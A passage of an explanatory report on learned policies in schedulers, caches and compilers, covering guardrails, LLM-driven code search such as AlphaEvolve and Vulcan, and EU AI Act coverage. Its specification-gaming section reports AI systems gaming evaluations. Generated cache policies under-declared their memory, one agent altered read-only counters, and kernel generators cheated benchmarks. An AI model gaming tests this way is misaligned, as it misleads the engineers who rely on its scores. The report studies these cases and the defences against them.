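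Someone also has to set the thresholds, and a reasonable-looking number can be wrong. Suppose a healthy LinnOS model has a false-submit rate of 4%, and a guardrail checks the rate every second and disables the model if it exceeds 5%. On a server with 1,000 reads a second, chance alone would push the rate over 5% in about one check in 20, so the guardrail would disable the model after about 20 seconds on average. On a server with 100,000 reads a second, chance would almost never push the rate that high. Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically to fit the system's observed behaviour. That would reduce false alarms, but if the model is already performing badly, the limits would be set to allow bad performance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* found simple safeguards quite effective, provided that people who understood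 the system designed them.

Some harm occurs before a check on effects can detect it. This is acceptable for slow reads or wasted power. But when a single decision can disconnect a customer, the operator needs a limit that applies before the action, such as a maximum number of restarts per day.

A fallback that nobody uses may stop working. Operating-system heuristics are less exposed to this than most software, because they depend on little history and can usually start making decisions immediately. YouTube also keeps its old policy in constant use on 1% of machines. But a fallback can also fail because the hardware around it has changed. Song and colleagues point out that a better eviction policy lets YouTube buy less memory for the same traffic. Suppose a service under the old policy sends 100 units of traffic to its slower store, and a learned policy reduces this to 91. If the operator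 later shrinks the store to handle only 95 units, switching to the fallback overloads it by about 5%. Operators can detect this only by regularly switching a whole site to the fallback at a busy time.

Hostile users can exploit guardrails too. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program might repeatedly trigger retraining. In measurements by Qiu and colleagues, a learned autoscaler's reward fell by 21.8% when the load on an application rose sharply, and the autoscaler needed about 107 episodes of retraining. It needed 98 more when the load dropped again. A customer who alternated between high and low load could keep the model retraining indefinitely. Limiting how often the model may retrain would stop this, but it would also delay retraining after a genuine change.

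An attacker might instead trigger the fallback, which would disable the model for everyone on the machine. Applying guardrails separately to each program or group of programs, as BPFence does for security rules, would help because attackers would mostly affect themselves.

An attacker can also do the opposite and keep a guardrail from acting when it should. If someone falsifies the queue lengths that a load balancer reports, the system appears safe while requests pile up, and the fallback never takes over. Al-Eryani examines what a monitor must be able to observe to remain reliable under such an attack. The risk is greatest when the model and the guardrail use the same measurements, because one false value then affects both. SOL's core-lending agent partly avoids this because its model learns from processor use, while its final check measures how long customers' programs have waited for a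 core.

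## Readable policies and heuristics written by language models

A guardrail can stop a bad policy without anyone knowing why it was bad. Engineers who can read the policy might find its faults before users do. They can try to fit a readable explanation to a neural network, or have a language model write the policy as ordinary code.

### Explanations fitted to neural networks

Metis, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns a neural policy into a decision tree. It runs the network on many inputs, records the decisions and fits a tree to them. It then lets the tree make the decisions, records what the network would have done in the resulting situations, and refits the tree. This produces rules such as "if less than five seconds of video is buffered, choose the lowest quality". Meng and colleagues applied Metis to Pensieve, the learned video policy, and found that Pensieve almost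 never chose two of its six quality levels.

Trustee (Jacobs et al., 2022) fits small decision trees to classifiers that detect attacks and other kinds of network traffic. Several of these classifiers had learned shortcuts, relying on details that predicted the correct label in the training data but would not on a real network.

Agua, a later system by Patel and colleagues, explains a neural network's decisions with concepts such as "the network speed is fluctuating". One fitted function uses the neural network's internal values to estimate how strongly each concept applies, and a second predicts the decision from those estimates.

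All three produce an approximation of the network. If a tree agrees with the network on 97% of inputs, an auditor who reads the tree is wrong about the other 3%, which may well include the rare cases that matter most. A policy written as code doesn't have this gap, because the auditor reads the policy itself.

### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system that Google DeepMind uses to search for code:

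1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the database, where promising programs become the basis for later edits.

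FunSearch, an older system, changed a single function of at most 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, which makes the result harder to read. Engineers can have another language model grade each program for simplicity and include the grade in the score, though the grade, like the rest of the score, only approximates what they want.

### A scheduling rule for Borg

A server that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processor cores are idle. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for its Borg scheduler that leaves fewer resources stranded in this way. Let c be the share of a server's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The server's score is then:

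−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the server with the highest score, among other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they aren't, so the rule prefers servers where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. For a job that needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory, three servers might score as follows:

| Server | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
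|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.6 | 12 cores, 4 GB |
| C | 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

An auditor can learn things from reading this formula for a few minutes that would take experiments to discover in a neural network. The formula uses only four numbers, none of which identifies the customer. A job that requested no processor time would cause a division by zero, so an auditor would ask whether Borg accepts such jobs. The formula also ranks the emptiest server, C, first. This seems to work against the goal of freeing whole servers, which Ling and colleagues pursue with lifetime predictions.

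Even seven lines of code can mislead, though. In the version that Novikov and colleagues print, c and m are named "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual". A residual is normally what is left over, so a reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule favors servers that the job would almost fill, which is the opposite of what it does.

Reading the formula also doesn't show how much it saves. To find out, Google ran the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then released it to the whole fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). A mistake in the rule could do only limited damage, because the rule ranks servers that have already passed Borg's check that they can run the job.

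Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural policy. They report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

### Other uses at Google

Google has deployed another evolved heuristic to determine how to split large matrix multiplications when training its Gemini models. It made these multiplications 23% faster on average and shortened training by 1%.

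Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that AlphaEvolve improved a heuristic in Spanner, one of Google's databases, so that the database writes 20% less data to storage for each request. Google also uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing its next generation of TPU chips. AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, a job that had taken months, but the update does not make clear whether those policies are in use.

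Customers can also use AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna told Google Cloud that a three-week search had explored nearly 6,000 programs and found rewrites "no engineer would have tried".

The update includes no code for the Spanner or cache heuristics, so for now only people at Google can read them. Some results may be hard to understand even for people who can read them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of the new chip circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon.

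### "Barbarians at the Gate"

In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley tried this kind of search on 11 research problems. They mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20.

One problem was how to finish a job cheaply before a deadline. Cloud providers rent out spare "spot" machines at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any time. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule. When the job is behind, the policy uses any available spot machine, including ones that are soon taken back, and each switch adds set-up time. The evolved policy tracks recent availability and waits if spot machines look short-lived and there is time to spare. It increased savings by an average of 7% over Uniform Progress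 and met every deadline.

Another search produced a program that spreads the work of a large AI model across graphics processors. It balanced the load as well as an unpublished program from a leading AI lab and ran in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6. A third search tripled the speed of a program that reorders database tables before a language model reads them.

Some searches were less successful. For one version of a database transaction-ordering problem, OpenEvolve returned an algorithm that the language model had probably seen in training. Another search produced a method for compressing model weights that did 14.2% worse than the existing method on a measure of the compressed model's predictions.

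The gains also depend on luck. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, repeated each search three times, with three search programs and two language models. With GPT-5, two of the three search programs produced spot-machine policies that cost more on average than Uniform Progress. On a problem about moving data between clouds, the average costs with GPT-5 were 10% to 52% higher than the human design's. An engineer can afford to run several searches at these prices and keep the best result, but a single search may well produce a policy worse than the existing heuristic.

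Cheng, Liu and colleagues write that they readily understood the generated programs in all their case studies. But they know these problems well, and they describe identifying each program's main ideas. In their simplified code, Uniform Progress takes about 25 lines. The evolved policy takes about 45 and calls other functions that set safety margins and determine when to lock the job onto a full-price machine. A reader can understand "wait if spot machines look unreliable" without knowing how all these settings interact just before a deadline.

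### Cache policies that passed their tests

Dwivedula and colleagues looked more closely at the code. Before building Vulcan, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write cache eviction policies for libCacheSim, a widely used simulator, and placed few restrictions on what the model could change. They scored each policy on ten recorded workloads.

In the first experiment, the model wrote fifty policies in a loop. It received any error messages and the best earlier policies with their scores. A policy in libCacheSim has to declare how many bytes of metadata it keeps about each item, such as a count of past requests. The simulator uses this number to decide whether the cache is full. The generated policies declared 16 bytes per item but allocated up to 40, so they could keep more items than the cache had room for, which raised their hit rates.

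How much it helps depends on the size of the items. Suppose a cache holds a million bytes and each item is 100 bytes:

| Notes per item | Items that fit | Memory really used |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes, declared honestly | 7,142 | 1,000,000 bytes |
| 40 bytes, declared as 16 | 8,620 | 1,207,000 bytes |

The false declaration gives the policy 21% more room. With items of 4,096 bytes, a common size for disk blocks, it would gain only 0.6%.

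It is hard to tell how much the scores in the experiment were inflated. The paper's main text attributes the false declarations to several policies, including the best one, while the appendix attributes them to all fifty. The reported gains also differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the best policy after a manual repair had a miss ratio 1.2% to 13.66% lower than FIFO's.

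In the second experiment, the researchers used Claude Code, an agent that could search the simulator's source code and run its own tests. It wrote ten policies, taking 11 to 28 minutes and costing about $3.20 for each. None used the memory loophole, but four altered internal counters that a policy may read but not change. Several, including the best, overwrote a value that the simulator keeps for each item and used the space to store the current time. Any other part of the simulator that relied on that value would then have used incorrect data.

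The second-best policy contained a double free, which means it released the same piece of memory twice. After the first release, another part of the program may be using that memory, so the second can corrupt data or crash the program. Usually the policy chooses which item the simulator removes, but the simulator can also delete a particular item by name. The bug was in the code for deletion by name, which the tests never used. A real video cache might delete items by name whenever someone takes down a video.

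### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on a proxy objective, here the simulated hit rate, in a way that its designers did not intend. The false memory declarations qualify, because they raised the hit rate by breaking the limit that made the comparison fair. The double free is an ordinary bug, because it didn't raise the hit rate. The altered counters are probably an ordinary bug too, since nothing in the paper suggests that they raised it.

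The definition of gaming doesn't require intent. The model may have miscounted the bytes by mistake in its first policy. The search then favours any miscount that raises the score, because high-scoring programs go into later prompts. Engineers can test for gaming by closing the loophole and scoring the program again, and any part of the gain that disappears was due to gaming.

AI developers usually call this reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) mentions an early example in which a simulated boat went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race. In the Berkeley case study on detecting failures in multi-agent AI systems, some programs got high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation.

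The best-documented infrastructure cases involve GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. An outsider discovered this by examining the published code. Sakana AI apologised, and said in a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that it had closed many of the loopholes.

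At Databricks, Li, Khudia and Jin, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, describe three ways in which generated kernels looked better than they were:

- One reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt, so it skipped work that a fair test would have included.
- Another bundled many operations into a single launch, while the program it was competing with had to launch each one separately.
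- A third was fast on the input sizes in the visible tests and slow on others.

The Databricks team now clears leftover code before each run, measures time with more than one timer, hides some of the tests, and flags any speed-up above about 100-fold as physically implausible. Checking has become the bottleneck because drafts are easy to produce, but each has to run several times, by itself, on a real processor.

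Even careful comparisons of output miss some faults. They usually accept small differences, to allow for rounding. Wafer, a start-up, found a generated kernel that used more of the processor's fast memory than allowed and read whatever data lay beyond the limit. Wafer caught the fault by running the kernel repeatedly and requiring exactly the same output each time.

People also overfit to benchmarks, which Brooker (2025), a software engineer, calls a systemic problem that computer systems research has had for decades. But an automated search tries far more variants than a person would, so it is more likely to find any loophole. More capable models may not solve the problem. MIRI found mixed results on whether they game their objectives more often, though they do it in more sophisticated ways.

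### Narrow interfaces and Anvil

Vulcan removes opportunities for such errors by having the language model write much less code. Engineers keep control of the code that collects measurements, stores them and carries out decisions. The model writes a decision function with one of two interfaces. VALUE turns the system's state into a single number, such as how fast to run a processor. RANK gives each candidate a score, such as how useful it would be to keep an item in the cache.

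A function that keeps no state between calls can't compute a moving average. Vulcan therefore provides ready-made "listeners" that track averages, percentiles and recent history, and the model selects which measurements to attach them to. In the spot-machine problem, savings were about 2.6 times as large with listeners as without.

The model writes its function in Anvil, a restricted language based on C++. Anvil guarantees three properties by leaving out the features that could violate them:

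| Guarantee | What Anvil leaves out |
|---|---|
| Memory safety: the program never reads or writes outside its own memory or releases memory twice | Pointers and arrays |
| No leaks: memory use doesn't grow without limit | Requests for new memory, and data kept between calls |
| Termination: the program always finishes | Recursion, and loops without a fixed limit |

A double free is therefore impossible to write in Anvil. The model also can't make a false memory declaration or alter the simulator's counters, because Vulcan's interface gives it access to neither.

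The guarantees depend on other code being correct. Anvil programs call listeners that engineers wrote in ordinary C++, and a memory bug in a listener would affect every policy that used it. The translator that turns Anvil into C must also be correct. Together, the Vulcan library and the translator contain about 7,000 lines, which engineers have to review once instead of reviewing every new policy for memory bugs.

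These restrictions seem to reduce performance only a little. On the spot-machine problem with one region, Vulcan's policy saved 1.7 times as much as the best policy from an unrestricted search with the same budget. With several regions, it saved about 7% less. On cache workloads, Vulcan's policies beat all nine existing algorithms in 2 of 32 tests and came in the top three in 13.

But an interface can be too narrow. Dwivedula and colleagues also tried a design inspired by HALP, in which LRU picked eight eviction candidates and the generated code chose among them. The best result was almost identical to plain LRU.

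Some tools generate the code themselves and use the language model only to suggest settings. Helion, a compiler for GPU kernels, does this and then measures which settings are fastest, as PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* explains. PyTorch reports that the resulting kernels are about as fast as those from the previous search method, with about a tenth as many trial runs.

### What Anvil does not guarantee

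An Anvil program can be safe and still make bad decisions. For example, a one-line scheduler can score each waiting program as minus its waiting time and run the one with the highest score. This scheduler has all three guarantees, but it always puts the longest-waiting program last, so on a busy machine some programs might never run. The engineers started one of Vulcan's searches from a memory policy that is also valid, but it scores every page as zero and so never moves anything.

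A program that is guaranteed to terminate can still be slow. A loop with a limit of a trillion steps will finish, but at a billion steps per second it takes about 17 minutes. Vulcan's searches use a timeout to filter out very slow cache policies, but the chosen policies still took on average 13 times as long to run as LRU.

Anvil also doesn't stop a policy from fitting its test workload too closely. During the search, Vulcan scored cache policies on only the first million requests of each recording, though Dwivedula and colleagues used the full recordings for their final results. Specification gaming is also possible if the evaluator has a loophole within the permitted interface. For example, listeners use memory, and if an evaluator didn't count that memory towards the size of the cache, a policy could gain an unfair advantage by attaching many listeners.

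Engineers would still need the other methods for these problems, such as replaying workloads that the search hasn't used and setting a run-time limit on waiting times.

### Whether anyone will read the code

Reading generated code can find faults that tests miss. Dwivedula and colleagues discovered the false memory declarations in their own experiment by reading policies that had compiled, run and scored well. The outsider who exposed Sakana AI's kernels also did so by examining them. Dwivedula and colleagues nevertheless argue that automatic generation at scale makes manual review impractical, so safety checks have to be automatic as well.

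Whether reviewing every policy is practical depends on how many there are. Google has one Borg rule, which many engineers can study. A company with 106 customers, three cache sizes and a new policy every three months would have 1,272 policies a year to review. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 636 hours, or about four months' work for one engineer. Reviewing one policy for each of 100,000 customers would take 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 25 engineers.

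Companies may skip reviewing generated policies long before review becomes impossible, because careful reading would be the most expensive step in the process. Vulcan's 32 cache policies cost $272 in model fees, or $8.50 each. Half an hour of an engineer's time costs several times the fee for one policy.

Vulcan does make each policy easier to read. All policies for a given task have the same interface and use the same measurements, and the two cache policies that Dwivedula and colleagues describe in detail are 29 and 50 lines long. Here is a simplified version of the shorter one, which evicts the item with the lowest score:

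score = (recency + 10 × frequency − log₂(size)) × (1 + 2 × recent evictions)

The last factor is supposed to favour items that the cache recently evicted and then reloaded. Suppose recency and frequency are both 1 and the item is 4,096 bytes, so log₂(size) is 12. The first bracket is then 1 + 10 − 12 = −1. An item with no recent evictions scores −1, but one with a single recent eviction scores −3, so the cache would evict it sooner. The factor therefore penalises recently evicted items whenever the first bracket is negative. The full 29-line program may handle this case.

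The longer policy has a term named "ghost_bonus", which is added to the score of recently evicted items and so helps them stay in the cache. Dwivedula and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a penalty. If researchers can misdescribe a short program in their own paper, a hurried reviewer with a thousand programs to check will make similar mistakes.

A program could do some of this reading instead. Anvil functions are short, have no memory of their own and contain only loops with fixed limits, so they should be much easier to verify than a neural network. An engineer could specify that a recent eviction must never lower an item's score, and a verifier would find the −1 and −3 above as a counterexample. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest stronger verification of behaviour as a next step, mainly so that the model can safely write more of the code. Until then, engineers could read only the policies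 with the most decision authority and any whose score seems too good.

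## Legal definitions of an AI system and what they exclude

Operators decide whether anyone reads a generated policy, verifies a model or tests its fallback, unless a law requires these checks. The broadest law that might require them is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's main duties apply to a learned component only if it meets the Act's definition of an "AI system" and the Act treats its use as high-risk.

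### The definition, element by element

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by seven elements, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains in turn. They apply as follows to HALP, YouTube's learned cache, and to plain LRU:

| Element | HALP | LRU |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Evicts items without a person's approval | The same |
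| May adapt after release (optional) | Keeps learning in service | Never changes |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Fewer missed bytes | Fewer misses |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Derives its weights from past requests | No, programmers wrote the rule |
| Outputs predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Scores and evictions | Evictions |
| Can influence a physical or virtual environment | Changes what the cache holds | The same |

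Only the fifth element of the EU AI Act's definition, the ability to infer, excludes a least recently used (LRU) cache policy. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined for a machine to execute. A system can infer if its builders used machine learning or an approach that reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

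The Commission reads the fifth element as mainly about how a system is built, and an element doesn't have to be present during both building and use. Borg's lifetime model therefore qualifies even though its weights stay fixed between releases. Under the seven elements alone, nearly every trained model in a scheduler, cache or compiler would be an AI system.

### What the guidelines take out again

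Paragraphs 41 to 51 of the guidelines describe systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner". There are four groups:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as a database that lists last month's buyers of a product;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula;
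- simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The exclusion for optimisation matters most for infrastructure. It covers machine-learning models that speed up optimisation with "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". The Commission's examples include a weather simulation in which a model approximates cloud physics, and a satellite network in which a model predicts traffic and helps to allocate power and bandwidth. Apart from the satellites, the second example closely resembles DOTE, the learned traffic-engineering system.

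The satellite system is supposed to perform about as well as established methods. Taken literally, this condition would exclude from the definition a learned allocator that matches the old method, but might not exclude one that clearly beats it. Engineers usually adopt a learned component because they expect it to perform better, as YouTube did with HALP.

In paragraph 45, the Commission explains that it excludes these systems because they adjust themselves to improve computational performance, rather than adjusting their "decision making models in an intelligent way". For a learned scheduler, these can be the same adjustment, because it improves performance by changing how it makes decisions.

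The guidelines aren't consistent about optimisation either. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, published in February 2025 by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, makes three objections to the guidelines. First, it argues that logistic regression, a simple statistical method named in paragraph 42, is excluded only when it is used for optimisation, so a logistic regression that decides who gets public benefits would still be an AI system. Second, it argues that recital 12 treats learning, reasoning or modelling as enough to go beyond basic data processing, yet the guidelines classify the excluded optimisation models as basic data processing while acknowledging that they can infer. Third, ICCL calls some of the reasons for exclusion strange. The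 guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system is basic, and they exclude simple predictors because of their performance.

ICCL was responding to the February 2025 version, but the July text keeps the passages it criticised. The objection about long use is hard to answer. Processor makers have used perceptrons in branch predictors for years, and if long use counts against classifying a system as AI, these predictors would look less like AI every year without any change in how they work.

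The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission says that no list can settle every case automatically.

### Four components

A cache policy can use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose training on past requests gives z = 1 − 0.5 × (hours since the last request). An item last requested two hours ago has a 50% chance of another request soon, and one last requested six hours ago has a 12% chance. The cache evicts the item with the lowest probability. With only this feature, that is always the item unused for longest, so the policy makes the same decisions as LRU.

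This policy is probably outside the definition because the guidelines name logistic regression, the aim is computational performance, and a basic rule achieves the same result. ICCL's concern about decisions on people's benefits doesn't apply. The argument for including the policy is that its weights come from data. That argument would be stronger if engineers added features and the policy began to differ from LRU.

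The wording supports either including or excluding a neural network that examines all waiting jobs and picks a server for each. The satellite example suggests exclusion, since dividing processors and memory among jobs resembles dividing power and bandwidth among regions. But the network replaces the established method instead of speeding it up, and retraining changes how it decides, which both favor inclusion. The case for excluding Borg's lifetime model is stronger because it only supplies a prediction to an existing scheduler, much as the weather model supplies estimates to a physics simulation.

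A compiler that contains an inlining model like Google's, trained by reinforcement learning, has a fairly strong claim to be an AI system. The guidelines list reinforcement learning among the techniques that enable inference. Although compiler engineers call inlining an optimisation, the model doesn't help a mathematical optimisation algorithm run faster. It replaces a hand-written rule, and in Google's tests it outperformed that rule. The programs the compiler produces don't contain the model, so compiling them this way wouldn't make them AI systems.

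AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Borg, which is fixed code written by a language model, is the hardest of these cases. Recital 12 doesn't clearly exclude it, because people didn't define the rule on their own. The rule also doesn't fit the Commission's description of basic data processing, which requires that no learning occur "at any stage of the system lifecycle". An automated search derived the rule by testing candidates on workloads, and the recital mentions deriving "models or algorithms" from data.

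The finished rule, however, only does arithmetic on four numbers. AlphaEvolve did the inferring, and Borg doesn't run AlphaEvolve. If an engineer had written the same formula, it would be a classical heuristic. Two identical files could therefore have different legal status depending on whether an engineer or AlphaEvolve wrote them, and no test of the files would reveal the difference. A regulator would probably treat the finished code as a heuristic, but the definition's wording doesn't require that.

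Whether a component counts as an AI system usually has few consequences under the EU AI Act, because the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under it. However, Article 4 does require providers and users of any AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Safety components of critical infrastructure

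An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* sets out three conditions that a system must meet to be high-risk under this use. It must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a government must have designated its operator as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on essential services.

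Operators don't have to tell their suppliers about the designation and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to find out whether the third condition holds.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on all high-risk uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). To be a safety component of infrastructure under the draft, a system must directly protect its physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting damage or supervising another safety system. Systems that only optimise performance don't qualify, and neither do systems used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web summary of the draft, includes these examples:

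| Use of the AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Directly protects people and equipment |
| Optimising a network or predicting its load | No | Improves service but has no direct safety function |
| Controlling traffic signals and giving some vehicles priority | Yes | Failure could cause collisions or delay ambulances |
| Forecasting imbalances in an electricity grid | No | Has no direct link to potential harm |
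| Predicting when roads need maintenance | No | Is one precaution among several |

None of the four test components would be high-risk under this draft. Narya, Azure's failure predictor, is a less clear case. The draft excludes several fault-prediction tools because other safeguards remain or a person decides what to do, whereas Narya can restart servers by itself. It would probably be excluded too, because its purpose is to keep customers' virtual machines running rather than to protect the building or the people in it.

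In the grid example, the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it treats this harm as indirect and places the system outside the high-risk class. It would presumably also exclude a cloud scheduler that took an ambulance service's dispatch software offline, but not a traffic signal that delayed the ambulance itself.

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Its website still described the guidelines as a draft in September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* notes that national authorities are expected to follow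 them.

### The 2026 amendment on performance optimisation

Lawmakers have meanwhile put a similar exclusion into the Act itself, where it is binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It treats a component as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

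A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its provider intended.

The exclusion covers infrastructure because Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", not only for regulated products. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical digital infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives only the 2028 date for the new paragraphs, which is later than the date for infrastructure.

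Suppose a learned controller adjusts a data centre's cooling to save electricity. Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it because its purpose is efficiency, but Article 6(1b) includes it again if a wrong setting could start a fire. If independent thermostats would shut the servers down long before that, the controller remains excluded because its failure endangers nobody. The legal answer therefore depends on the controller's decision authority, including the safeguards around it. The answer is unclear if overheating would ruin the servers without hurting anyone, because the new definition mentions property but Article 6(1b) doesn't.

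The same test might cover a scheduler for a cloud that hospitals depend on. The draft guidelines emphasize direct protection, which suggests that it wouldn't. But they appeared before lawmakers adopted the amendment, and the phrase "would endanger" by itself leaves open how direct the danger must be.

Many existing components will also be exempt because high-risk systems in service before December 2027 don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It's unclear whether routine retraining, like that of Borg's lifetime model, would count as a significant change.

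### Rules that don't depend on the definition

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (2022), requires most medium-sized and large providers of cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks to report significant incidents. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification. An outage like Cloudflare's would have to be reported whether or not a model was at fault. But the report doesn't have to state whether a learned component was involved, and a learned policy that wastes a few percent of a database's capacity would not be a significant incident.

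Article 8 of the Critical Entities Resilience Directive exempts digital infrastructure from the directive's duty to report disruptions because NIS2 already imposes a reporting duty. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* nevertheless lists digital infrastructure among the sectors that must report disruptions under the directive in addition to serious AI incidents.

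The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, such as operating systems and routers. From December 2027, when its main duties are due to apply, manufacturers will have to handle security flaws and draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. A high-risk AI system that meets this law's cybersecurity requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

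Bills of materials can list models. CycloneDX, a widely used format, added a component type for machine-learning models in 2023, and its main rival, SPDX, added a profile for AI in 2024. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't specifically require manufacturers to list models, and they don't have to publish their bills of materials. A model that engineers have compiled into a larger program may never appear as a separate item, and a heuristic written by a language model is just source code. The Act covers only products placed on the market, so it excludes software like Borg that a company runs for itself. An auditor reading even a complete entry would learn that a model exists and which version it is, but not what the model is allowed to decide.

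In the United States, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. It exempted defence and national security systems, research, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The last exemption would probably cover a learned query optimiser inside a commercial database. The federal approach has otherwise been broader than the EU's. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office instructed agencies not to treat any system as too simple to be AI, so the logistic-regression cache policy could have counted. The office replaced that memorandum in 2025 but kept the inventories. Because these list what agencies use AI for, the scheduler inside a rented cloud is unlikely to appear.

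State laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, are much further from covering infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each training example. The largest infrastructure model in the NN4Sys verification benchmark has 37 million parameters, so training it on a billion examples would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is roughly 450 million times higher. A heuristic written by a language model isn't a frontier model either, even if the language model is above the threshold.

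### Whether the exclusions make sense

The main argument for the exclusions is that the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, which most caches and compilers barely affect. Lawmakers explained the 2026 amendment the same way, saying the old definition of a safety component could classify more systems as high-risk than the danger justified.

Vague boundaries also make systems hard to classify. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) assessed a sample of AI systems under an earlier draft of the Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. Critical infrastructure was one of the main areas of doubt. This supports clear exclusions, though it doesn't show that the current ones exclude the right systems.

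Compliance would also be difficult. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised technical standards meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply had been published by October 2026. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it is hard to see how a person could oversee a cache that makes its decisions in microseconds.

The 2026 amendment lists the risks that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. Researchers have found all of these except bias in infrastructure models, so the exclusions can be justified only if the harm these models cause is small. That argument is convincing for an inliner but much less so for a scheduler that runs essential services.

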